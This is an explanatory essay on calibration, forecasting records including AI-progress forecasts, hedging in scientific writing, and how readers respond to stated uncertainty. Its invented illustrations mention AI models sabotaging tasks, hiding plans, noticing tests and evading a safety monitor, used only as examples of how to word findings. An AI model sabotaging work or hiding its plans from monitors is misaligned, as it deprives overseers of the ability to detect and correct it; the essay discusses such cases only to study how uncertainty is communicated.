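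Calibration tests can make a sensible person look overconfident if the questions are unrepresentative. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, it is sensible to predict heads at 80% for every toss. But a researcher who happened to pick mostly tosses that came up tails would find someone who did this badly overconfident. *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, a philosophy paper, examines the wider question of how researchers infer from quiz results that people are more confident than their evidence warrants.

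Respondents with closer ties to LessWrong were slightly better calibrated. The 127 with at least 1,000 karma were overconfident by only 0.14 questions out of ten, and the 91 who had attended a full workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches the community's techniques, by 0.15. But the 260 respondents with the highest scores on intelligence or college admission tests were overconfident by similarly little. A combined measure of involvement in the community accounted for less than 1% of the variation in overconfidence. Practice may help a little, or the site may attract and keep people who were already careful.

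### Published records

A public record of forecasts takes years to build, compared with a few minutes for a quiz. Alexander has graded his own forecasts every year since 2014. His graph for 2016, which compares his stated probabilities with how often the events happened, drew praise on the economics blog Econlib (2017). One of the blog's readers was less impressed and thought Alexander might just be learning to make fewer predictions.

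The reader had a point about self-graded records in general, since authors who choose their own questions can look well calibrated at 99% by including plenty of near-certainties. Comparing their answers with someone else's answers to the same questions is more informative. Another LessWrong blogger makes this possible for Alexander's list, going through it each year and saying which predictions they would buy or sell at his odds.

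Small samples also make calibration hard to judge. The list in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions* opens with an 80% chance that Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 50%, 5% that plans to add justices to the Supreme Court would clearly go ahead, 80% that Andrew Yang would be mayor of New York and 5% that California would recall its governor. None of these happened. The Brier score for the four is 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time, but it is almost worthless as evidence about Scott Alexander's forecasting because two surprises in American politics account for nearly all of it.

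His readers argue every year about whether predictions at 50% mean anything. They mean very little on a calibration graph, because "Yang wins: 50%" and "Yang loses: 50%" express the same belief, but one counts as a hit and the other as a miss. The result therefore depends on how the author words the prediction.

Many writers review their past predictions less formally. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a LessWrong author gave each forecast a letter grade based on how close it came, but calibration can't be calculated from such grades. The first forecast was that a post written by AI with minimal prompting would get at least 30 upvotes on LessWrong in 2022. The author graded it "probably D" and admitted to not looking very hard for such a post.

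### Forecasts of AI progress

Unlike quiz questions, whose answers already exist when people respond and which have little to do with one another, forecasts about AI take years to resolve and tend to go wrong together. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement.

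| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
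| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median of about 2054. Todd: 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |

Almost everyone expected slower AI progress than occurred. Superforecasters, whose reputation rests largely on geopolitics, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This is the clearest evidence that forecasting skill in one field may not carry over to AI, and a reason to be cautious about inferring good AI forecasts from good quiz scores. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

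Todd's own record shows how little can be learned from a handful of forecasts. Three of his five formal ones fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If those had been 80% ranges and the questions had been independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have done this badly about a quarter of the time. But the questions weren't independent. In early 2025 Todd did not know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the new trend held, several forecasts failed at once. His 7% for the mathematics problem scores 0.86, close to the worst possible, although events given a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14.

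A year earlier, the same kind of check had given the opposite result. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, an Alignment Forum post, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that had seemed reasonably compelling. If they were right, models might by August have been completing half of all software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, but they were not. Progress was faster than in 2024, with the length of task that models could manage doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185, but there was no great jump. Greenblatt's check was specific and public, as calibration requires, but the earlier judgment can't be given a Brier score because "reasonably compelling" is not a probability.

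Nobody seems to have scored a large set of probabilities from alignment posts. The evidence therefore suggests only that LessWrong users are fairly well calibrated on quizzes, and that people, including those who habitually state probabilities, have tended to underestimate AI in the last two years.

### When the estimates of 2026 can be scored

Some prominent numbers from 2026 will soon have a score, and others may never get one.

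| Estimate | What would settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panel: by the end of 2026, the best model will reach an 80% success rate on software tasks of three to four hours | METR's measurements | From January 2027 |
| Shane Legg: 65% for "minimal AGI" before 2028 | Agreement that an AI system can do the mental tasks most people do | January 2028, if people agree |
| Evan Hubinger: more than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade | Human survival | September 2036 |
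| Forecasting panel: 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | A vote of the panel | Any year up to 2100 |

Both panel forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The one about task length specifies a number, a date and an outside organisation to measure the result. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, but these forecasts already look too low, because METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

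The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel's median expert gave a date of 2050 and its median superforecaster 2047, but both dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median member of each group thought such agreement 80% likely, so an expert who held both median views would give it only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of happening by 2050. The question is also about what panelists will say, which may differ from what AI can do. The institute has had trouble with this distinction before, and revised an earlier report after a reader showed that it had misread answers to a question about other panelists' future views.

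Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower bar. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. He then put the chance at 50% by 2028. Digg reported in November 2026, in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, that he had provisionally raised it to 65%. At 50%, his Brier score would have been 0.25 whatever happened. At 65%, it will be 0.12 if he is right and 0.42 if he is wrong. "Before 2028" also fixes the deadline, whereas "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. The remaining weakness is the definition, since people could disagree in January 2028 about whether a system handles the tasks most humans do.

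Hubinger is a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. His estimate covers the next decade, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), and he considers the risk from current models low. "More than 10%" is a minimum that fits both 11% and 60%, so it can't be scored exactly. The words "more than" are also easily lost in retelling. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept them, but Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) dropped them.

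If the worst happens, nobody will be left to score the estimate. If it does not, a forecaster who said 10% will score 0.01 and one who said 1% will score 0.0001. The second score is better, but survival would be only weak evidence for the more optimistic view. The first forecaster gave it a 90% chance and the second 99%, so it would multiply the odds in favour of the second by only 1.1. Anyone who wants to judge Hubinger's estimate before the outcome is known has to examine his reasons or ask him for related predictions that will resolve sooner.

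## Hedging in scientific articles compared with explicit confidence statements

Scientists rarely put a percentage beside a claim in a journal article. They write that a drug "may" help or that results "suggest" a cause, and leave readers to work out how much doubt the word expresses. Linguists have studied such hedges for decades, so there is much more evidence about them than about epistemic status headers.

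### What hedges and boosters do

Studies of hedging usually start from the work of the linguist Ken Hyland. His *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) defines a hedge as any wording that shows a lack of commitment to a statement's truth, or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. The second part means that writers can hedge claims they fully believe.

A hedge can limit a claim to what the evidence supports. Biologists who write that X "may cause" Y are offering a plausible inference rather than an established fact. A hedge can also protect the author. Researchers make their names with strong new claims, but a strong claim that turns out wrong can damage their reputation, so they distance themselves from their claims. One way is to make the evidence the subject of the sentence, as in "the model implies", so that nobody in particular is making the claim. A hedge can also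 be polite. A journal's readers include rivals whose agreement the author needs, and by writing "we suggest" instead of making a flat assertion, the author leaves them room to disagree.

Hyland adds that these uses of hedging overlap and that it is often impossible to tell which one a writer intended. A researcher who writes that training "may" teach models to hide their plans might think this 60% likely, or might be almost sure of it but expect a hostile referee or want to spare a colleague who has argued the opposite. Stating an honest credence removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't soften the disagreement with the colleague.

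Unlike hedges, boosters such as "clearly" and "prove" present a matter as settled. In *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, Hyland (1998) examined both devices in 56 articles from eight disciplines and interviewed academics about them. He concluded that writers' use of them depends heavily on the understandings and conventions of their discipline.

Authors who hedge for protection can overdo it. Oxford University Press' *The problem with overqualified research* examines a sentence with five hedges from a cancer article, including those in the claim that testosterone "might possibly be beneficial" to the heart and blood vessels. Two of the five could be cut without strengthening the claim, since "might possibly" expresses no more doubt than "might". In a sample of about 1,000 articles, pairs of hedges such as "could indicate" increased faster than single hedges as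 an article's use of "may", "might", "can" and "could" increased.

### Differences between fields

The 56 articles Hyland studied averaged 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, not far below the rate of 18.5 for passive verbs in academic prose.

| Discipline | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 |
| Biology | 13.6 |
| Sociology | 13.3 |
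| Physics | 9.6 |
| Mechanical engineering | 9.6 |
| Electrical engineering | 8.2 |

Hyland's explanation is that physicists and engineers mostly write for people who work on the same few problems and accept the same methods. In marketing or sociology, researchers have less control over what they study and their readers share fewer assumptions, so authors have to argue for more. Hedges also disappear as a field comes to accept a claim. In three disciplines Hyland compared, hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks.

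Seven articles per discipline is a small sample, but much larger studies have found a similar pattern. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (Shao and Sourati, 2025) used a language model trained on people's ratings of certainty to score the concluding sentences of more than 20 million abstracts. Authors in physics, mathematics, computer science and engineering sounded surer than those in psychology, sociology and economics, and biologists sounded least sure. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a large language model to rate the claims in eight journals from 1 to 10, and the ratings were also highest in the formal sciences and lowest in the humanities and social sciences. A low hedge count in a physics paper may therefore reflect physicists' habits more than its author's confidence.

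### Long-term trends

The best-known evidence that scientists now hedge less comes from a single journal, *Science*. Yao, Wei and Wang (2023), in *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, counted hedging words in 2,652 articles it published between 1997 and 2021. The rate fell 42%, from about 116 per 10,000 words to about 67. They linked the decline to an increasingly promotional style of science writing.

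A longer record of medical writing shows that writers can use one kind of hedge less often without becoming less cautious. In 80 articles from the *British Medical Journal* between 1840 and 2007, first-person expressions such as "I think" and "in my opinion" made up 16% of all markers of uncertainty before 1881 but only 3% after 1960. Yet uncertain statements took up about a fifth of the text throughout, with no significant change between periods. Doctors had largely stopped writing "I believe" but still used impersonal hedges such as "it is possible that". Over the same period, teams reporting original research also replaced single doctors describing their cases in the journal.

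Epistemic status headers bring back some of the personal admissions that doctors stopped making in journal articles. In 1908, a doctor speculating in a journal about why a patient had recovered admitted, "I am not a bacteriologist", which a forum author could write in a header today.

Shao and Sourati's scores don't show a general decline in caution either. Conclusions in biology became less certain after 1970, and those in physics and computer science have changed little since about 1980. The decline in caution in *Science* is large, but it may reflect how one prestigious journal selects and edits its papers.

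### Abstracts and full texts since ChatGPT

Authors who use AI to draft or polish a paper may lose hedges, so researchers have looked for another shift since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) used 1.8 million engineering articles from 2015 to 2025, projected the pre-release trends forward, and measured how far the later abstracts departed from them. It also compared the full texts of 12,866 articles from before and after the release.

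| Kind of word | Abstracts, compared with the earlier trend | Full texts, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 13% fewer | 2% more, within the margin of error |
| Boosters | 20% more | 17% more |

Engineers' abstracts therefore became bolder in both respects, while the body text of their articles kept its hedges. The study has no control group, so it can't show that AI tools were the cause. New editorial policies or a different mix of authors could have produced similar changes.

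The fall was steeper in machine learning, the field closest to alignment. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that the frequency of ten common hedges in abstracts fell 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. At NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, the fall was 31%. These figures compare the periods before and after AI writing tools arrived without allowing for any earlier trend, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedges became rarer in the abstracts of preprints on AI, statistics and quantitative biology, but more common in those of medical preprints.

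Hedging rates from different studies are not comparable, because each study uses its own list of words. Hyland found eight to ten hedges per 1,000 words in engineering articles and Cokyasar found fewer than three, but this does not mean that engineers came to hedge a third as often.

Abstracts are a poor guide to how sure authors are. In six of the eight journals Thelwall studied, a language model rated the main claim as weaker in the discussion section than in the abstract or the conclusion. Thelwall didn't check the ratings against human readers, because the aim was to learn how an AI system would interpret the articles. Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that authors want the abstract to make an impression, and hedges weaken that impression. An epistemic status header puts the author's doubts at the top of a post, whereas journal articles tend to express the least doubt there.

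### What a hedge count misses

All these word counts measure doubt only if more hedges mean more doubt. Pei and Jurgens (2021) tested this assumption in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* by having trained readers rate, on a six-point scale, how certain scientific findings from abstracts and news reports sounded. The correlation between the number of hedges and the ratings had a magnitude of 0.55, so hedges accounted for only about 30% of the variation (0.55² ≈ 0.30). One sentence, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", contained no hedges, though few readers would take it for a confident claim.

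Pei and Jurgens also distinguished six aspects of a finding that an author can be sure or unsure about. The examples here are invented.

| Aspect | Example of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Number | *About* 40 test runs ended in sabotage |
| Extent | The model was *mostly* honest |
| Probability | Training *could* make sabotage more common |
| Framing | *We suspect* that the model noticed the test |
| Condition | The monitor will work *if* the model writes down its plans |
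| Suggestion | Developers should *probably* add a second monitor |

Hedges about probability or about what people should do made a finding sound much less certain, while hedges about numbers or extent made little difference. A count of hedges that weights "about 40" and "could" equally therefore misrepresents how readers interpret the sentence.

Another difficulty is that a hedge may express someone else's doubt. In "Lee suggested that monitors might fail, and we show that they do", the hedges describe Lee's position, and the writers have no doubts. Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, built a system that uses the whole sentence to determine whose uncertainty it expresses. It detected uncertainty with 81% accuracy on their test sentences, so it was wrong about roughly one in five.

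Readers also want to know whether a claim's wording fits its evidence, because a bold claim can be justified and even a hedged one can go too far. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *RIGOURATE*. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers and had eight AI models score each from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), based on the evidence in the rest of the paper and its peer reviews. Two human evaluators checked 30 of the claims and agreed with the scores reasonably well.

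They then reworded one claim from a paper Xiao had co-written. The claim was about a training method that moves a language model's internal representations of text towards a central point, the origin. They kept the evidence the same and scored each version with a model they had trained for the task.

| Wording | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| Observations "suggest" that the movement is "one of several dynamics" at work | 0.1 |
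| The representations move towards the origin, "with more areas now better defined" | 0.2 |
| The movement is "consistent" and "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.6 |
| "We formally prove" that the representations converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The last version scores worst because the paper contains experiments and no formal proof. The example shows that the model's scores depend on wording, but not that they depend on evidence, since a model that gave all bold language lower scores could have produced the same ranking. A fairer test would keep the wording fixed and weaken the evidence.

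Across the full set of claims, James and colleagues found that words such as "completely" and "guaranteed" became more common as overstatement rose, while "show" and "demonstrate" became slightly less common. All four would normally count as boosters. To catch exaggeration, an editor would do better to look for claims of completeness than to delete every "demonstrate".

### How readers turn words into numbers

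Even when a hedge expresses the author's degree of belief, readers may misjudge it. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, an EA Forum post, cites research in which people's interpretations of "maybe" ranged from 22% to 89%, and of "distinct possibility" from 21% to 84%. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, used the phrase "distinct possibility" just before Russia invaded Ukraine, so some listeners could have thought an invasion was unlikely and others that it was very likely.

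Some of the spread in such surveys comes from careless answers. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to rate the confidence of 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each. Some workers gave 100 to sentences that declined to answer the question, which should have scored 0. Tao and colleagues then kept only the ratings close to the average of workers who had followed the instructions, about 12,800 out of 50,000. This must have removed honest disagreement along with the careless answers, so the cleaned data make hedges look clearer than they are.

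### A standard scale for AI safety

One remedy is to agree on what the words mean. Egg Syntax (2024), in *AIS terminology proposal*, asked AI safety researchers to adopt the terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Climate scientists also have to explain risks to a public that includes confused people and hostile ones, and they have been refining their terms since the 1990s. *Words of estimative probability* lists the main ones, from the guidance for the panel's fourth assessment:

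| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, unlike those on Kesselman's list, so an event with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely. Egg Syntax prefers overlapping ranges for discussing risk, because researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that it is between 56% and 70% likely. But the two scales conflict. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on Kesselman's list and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The British government has a third scale with different boundaries. Authors who use one of these scales have to say which, and readers have to remember it.

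The proposal includes the objection that discussions of AI risk sometimes need more extreme probabilities than climate reports do. "Virtually certain" covers both 99% and 99.99%, although the chance of being wrong is a hundred times higher at 99%. Egg Syntax answers that numbers matter most at such extremes.

A separate suggestion, published alongside *AIS terminology proposal*, is to print the number in brackets after the term, as in "likely (75%)", so that readers don't have to look it up. In experiments with sentences from IPCC reports, readers agreed more closely on what a phrase meant when the number stood beside it than when they could consult a table. Once the number is there, however, the standard term adds little. In a reply to a comment, Egg Syntax agreed that giving the number is usually the best choice and said that the scale was for cases where authors find words more natural.

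### One finding in three forms

Suppose that the author of the invented post on monitors ran 100 sabotage attempts before training a small model and 100 afterwards. The monitor caught 80 of the first hundred and 62 of the second. The author could present this with a hedged sentence:

> Training may make it harder for monitors to catch sabotage.

Or with a credence:

> If anyone publishes a repeat of my test on a model at least ten times as large by the end of 2027, I think there is a 70% chance that the monitor in the first such repeat will catch less sabotage after training than before.

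Or with a header over the whole post:

> Epistemic status: two weekends of tests on one small model. Confident in the counts, unsure about larger models.

| Form | Scope | Precision | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged sentence | Any training, any monitor | Readers could take "may" for almost any probability | Almost nothing, since "may" allows for exceptions |
| Credence | One comparison in one future experiment | 70% | The predicted result can fail to appear |
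| Header | Everything in the post | Exact about the work, vague about the confidence | Someone could show that the tests never took place, but not that the author wasn't "unsure" |

The credence is the easiest to score, but someone would have to repeat the test, which may never happen. It also leaves out the author's reasons for believing the claim, some of which the header gives. The hedged sentence is the shortest and least informative, since someone who had run no tests could have written it.

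A fourth option is to report that the monitor caught 80 of 100 attempts before training and 62 of 100 afterwards, in one small model. That sentence has no hedges and would score as confident in a count of hedge words, yet it claims less than the sentence with "may". A reader who commented on the Oxford University Press article likewise argued that stating the range in which a claim holds, when authors can, is better than any hedge. The alignment author could give the plain result first, then the 70% for larger models, and keep the header for what the tests involved.

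### Hedging in alignment posts

None of the corpus studies above counted hedges on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and figures from journals can't substitute for that count. Forum authors don't have to satisfy referees, often write in the first person, and sometimes put their doubts in the header so that they can write boldly below it, as Branwen does. A program that skipped the header would classify such a post as overconfident, while one that included it would give a warning about the whole argument no more weight than any other line.

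A better study would ask people to rate how certain a post's main claim sounds with and without the header. If the author also published the result in a journal, the raters could compare the two versions. Field, author and evidence would then be roughly the same, so any remaining difference in certainty would be more likely to come from where the author published.

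## How readers respond to stated uncertainty

The journalist Ezra Klein suspects that stating doubt at the top of a post can make readers trust the post more. On the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours (*#94*, 2021), he said he appreciates that Scott Alexander and others sometimes put "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of very aggressive argument. But he wasn't sure whether readers then think "I should be careful with this" or decide that such a rational and self-critical author must be right. He also said that the economist Larry Summers was known in the US administration for asking colleagues what probability they put on things, and that people then pulled figures "out of thin air", which made their views sound more convincing.

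### What the objection assumes

Klein raised this as a question, and answering it means separating several claims. One is that readers think better of an author who states a probability. That alone would be harmless, because a reader who trusts the author and ends up 60% sure has understood the header correctly. The header misleads only if readers end up much more than 60% sure, or if they accept the 60% without asking whether the author's estimates are reliable.

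Klein also told 80,000 Hours that numbers can persuade readers when words would not. The philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's future gives his best guesses at how likely various disasters are, and Klein thought many readers would find "1 in 30" more convincing than "a low but real chance".

Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to give two groups the same long post, include the header for only one group, and ask both how likely the main claim is. But psychologists have run many experiments on shorter texts that bear on each of Klein's claims.

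### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser can sound unsure, or can say with confidence that the outcome is uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* In the first six studies, online workers predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more for correct predictions. Before each prediction, they read advice from a different person. The advice was always good because it came from betting markets, but the researchers varied its wording. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a post on an economics blog, quotes the results.

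| Wording of the advice | How participants rated it |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" | Better than "The Chicago Cubs will win the game" |
| "I am X% confident that..." | The same as a plain prediction |
| The team "will probably win" | Worse than a plain prediction |
| "I am not sure but..." | Worse than advice from someone who sounded confident |

According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), "probably" was the only uncertain wording that did worse than a plain prediction. Ranges, such as a total score between 197 and 217 points, and the phrase "more likely to win" did no worse. When people had to choose, more than four in five picked an adviser who gave approximate percentages over one who gave plain predictions. The economics blogger, who prepares population projections for local councils,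 wondered whether anyone would rather hear 95% than 100%, and guessed that people may not believe a forecaster who claims to be certain.

These results partly support Klein. A forceful post under a 60% header pairs a confident author with an uncertain claim, a combination that participants rated highly. An author who wrote "I'm really not sure about this" would probably have lost credibility, even if equally sure of the claim. But participants had good reason to value the percentages, because betting markets gave roughly accurate odds for each team, and "57%" conveys more of that information than "the Cubs will win".

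Gaertig and Simmons' *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023) comes closer to answering the harder question of whether stated uncertainty also makes bad advice persuasive. In 12 studies, 17,615 people made their own forecasts, mostly of sports scores, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or another person. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two American football teams would score a total of 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's for a possible bonus.

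In the ten sports studies, adding the interval made people about three percentage points more likely to follow the advice. Nine of the ten results were in this direction, and five were statistically significant. The effect did not depend on whether the advice was good or contained large random errors, so an interval can make people slightly more likely to follow bad advice. One explanation that Gaertig and Simmons suggest is that people whose own guess falls outside the interval may take this as a sign that they are far off. This would not apply to headers, because "60%" above a post gives readers nothing to compare their guess with.

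### Trust in a figure and in its source

Alignment posts also report facts, such as how often a monitor caught sabotage, and readers might be less forgiving of doubt about those than about sports forecasts, which everyone knows can fail. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on doubt about facts such as the number of tigers left in India. One text put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

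The table shows how much trust changed when the text mentioned uncertainty, pooled across the first four experiments. Changes are in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

| | Uncertainty as a range | Uncertainty in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03, within the margin of error | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered a survey. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who saw only "3.9%" did, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians who produced it about as much.

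These findings don't suggest that stating doubt makes people trust a source more, which was Klein's fear. They do fit his remark about Ord, because doubt stated in numbers reduced trust less than doubt stated in words. But readers may have had a sensible reason for the difference, since the range extended less than 5% either side of the unemployment figure, while "somewhat higher or lower" let them imagine a much bigger error.

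However, when an experiment varied the size of the uncertainty, participants found the unemployment figure about equally uncertain whether the range was half or twice its original width. They may not have known how wide such a range normally is. If people read headers the same way, they will notice that the author has doubts but pay little attention to whether the number is 60% or 80%.

The experiments also covered immigration, on which people already had strong opinions. Supporters and opponents trusted migration figures to different degrees, but stated uncertainty affected both groups similarly. This is mildly encouraging for posts about AI risk, whose readers often already hold firm views.

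### Saying that one is certain

Trying to keep readers' trust by sounding as sure as possible can backfire. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies, with 2,784 participants, in which people often believed a claim less when the speaker called it certain. In the first study, two locals in a pub give the driving distances to two towns. Alfred says that his town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says "I am certain" that his is 50 miles away. Of the participants who read this version, 58% thought Alfred was the more confident.

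People rarely say they are certain it is raining unless somebody disputes it, so the word "certain" can alert listeners to a disagreement. It also suggests that the speaker made a judgement, whereas a plain statement could report a measurement. "I am certain" was less credible than "it is certain". This fits the baseball studies, in which "a 57% chance" improved on a plain prediction but "I am X% confident" did not.

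The two sets of studies conflict on the effect of claiming certainty. In one of the baseball studies, advisers who began "I am very confident that" got better ratings than those who left it out. Perhaps a claim of certainty sounds defensive when anyone can look up the answer, as with a driving distance, but not when the answer isn't known yet, as with a game that hasn't started. If so, for the invented post on monitors, this would mean reporting that the monitor caught 62 of 100 attempts without adding "I'm certain", and saving statements of confidence for predictions about larger models.

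### When several authors agree

Readers of a forum seldom rely on a single post, and the way authors express confidence affects how readers combine their views. Mislavsky and Gaertig's *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2021) found, in eight studies with 7,334 participants, that people tend to average numeric forecasts but treat verbal forecasts that agree as grounds for a more extreme one. When two advisers both say 60%, most people settle on about 60%, but when both say "likely", many conclude that the event is very likely. In one study of share-price forecasts, as described in Chicago Booth Review, two advisers called a rise "rather likely", and more than 29% of participants then gave it a higher rating than either adviser had. Almost 90% of those who saw numeric forecasts did not go higher than either adviser.

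When people were given a number, most stayed close to it. This is the best evidence against the most worrying part of Klein's objection, that readers will believe the author "totally".

Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, traced the effect to whether a phrase points towards the event (positive) or away from it (negative). In an experiment with 597 people, participants took "a chance" to mean about 42% and "not completely certain" to mean about 52%. Yet a rise in the share price seemed more likely to them when two analysts said "a chance" than when one did, and less likely when two said "not completely certain". Two numerical forecasts also raised people's estimates, even when the forecasts were only 30–40%, but by less than two positive phrases did.

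Readers are sometimes right to treat agreement between authors as extra evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and two authors each reach 60% from independent evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they give odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If both authors rely on the same experiment, the probability stays at 60%. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the authors say what evidence they used.

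### Confidence that readers cannot check

The evidence so far suggests that readers handle a single stated probability fairly well. The bigger danger may come from authors who state a high probability without good grounds. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested what happens to advisers who do this. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser then named a ten-pound range and a level of confidence, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. Some advisers were right five times in a row and others were wrong five times in a row. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

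Under these conditions, advisers who were confident and wrong had the lowest average credibility rating, 2.23, compared with 2.84 for those who were unconfident and wrong. Confident advisers who were right scored 4.00, and unconfident ones who were right still scored 3.67.

The second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser was right. Some found out for free, some never did, and some could pay for the information with a ticket in the prize lottery. Sah and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

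Persuasiveness = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 165 would score 15/20, or 0.75. The last column adds alignment claims that put readers in a similar position.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident advisers | Unconfident advisers | A comparable alignment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63, not a significant difference | The best score on a public benchmark at the end of the year |
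| At a price | 0.77 | 0.54 | The result of an experiment that readers could repeat |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | The chance that AI systems take power by 2070 |

With free feedback, advisers' accuracy mattered far more than their confidence, and accurate advisers scored 0.82 compared with 0.53 for inaccurate ones. Without it, participants had little besides confidence to judge advisers by. Relying on confidence is reasonable if more confident people are usually right more often, but it lets people mislead readers by exaggerating how sure they are.

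When participants had to pay for feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. People therefore checked less when their adviser was confident, which is when an unnoticed mistake would mislead them most. This is mixed evidence on Klein's objection. An author who states 60% confidence probably invites more checking than one who states 95%, but the study had no advisers who left out their confidence, so it can't show whether stating 60% invites more checking than leaving out the header.

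Participants were also more cautious in rating their advisers than in following them. Confident advisers received an average credibility rating of 3.54 when participants had no feedback and 4.41 when participants had seen them be right, but participants followed both about equally. A survey asking forum users how much they trust confident authors might therefore underestimate those authors' influence.

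Sah and colleagues note that forecasts by politicians and consultants are often too vague, too conditional or too distant to assess. Many of the most important claims about AI risk have the same problem. An author who gives one of these claims a 60% probability will probably persuade fewer people than a rival who says 95%, and the rival may not be proved wrong in the author's lifetime. Even when readers can see a forecaster's record, it may do little to counter modest exaggeration. In an earlier experiment by Price and Stone, one adviser added 15 percentage points to another's forecasts of whether shares would rise or fall. After seeing how 24 forecasts turned out, participants still preferred the overconfident adviser.

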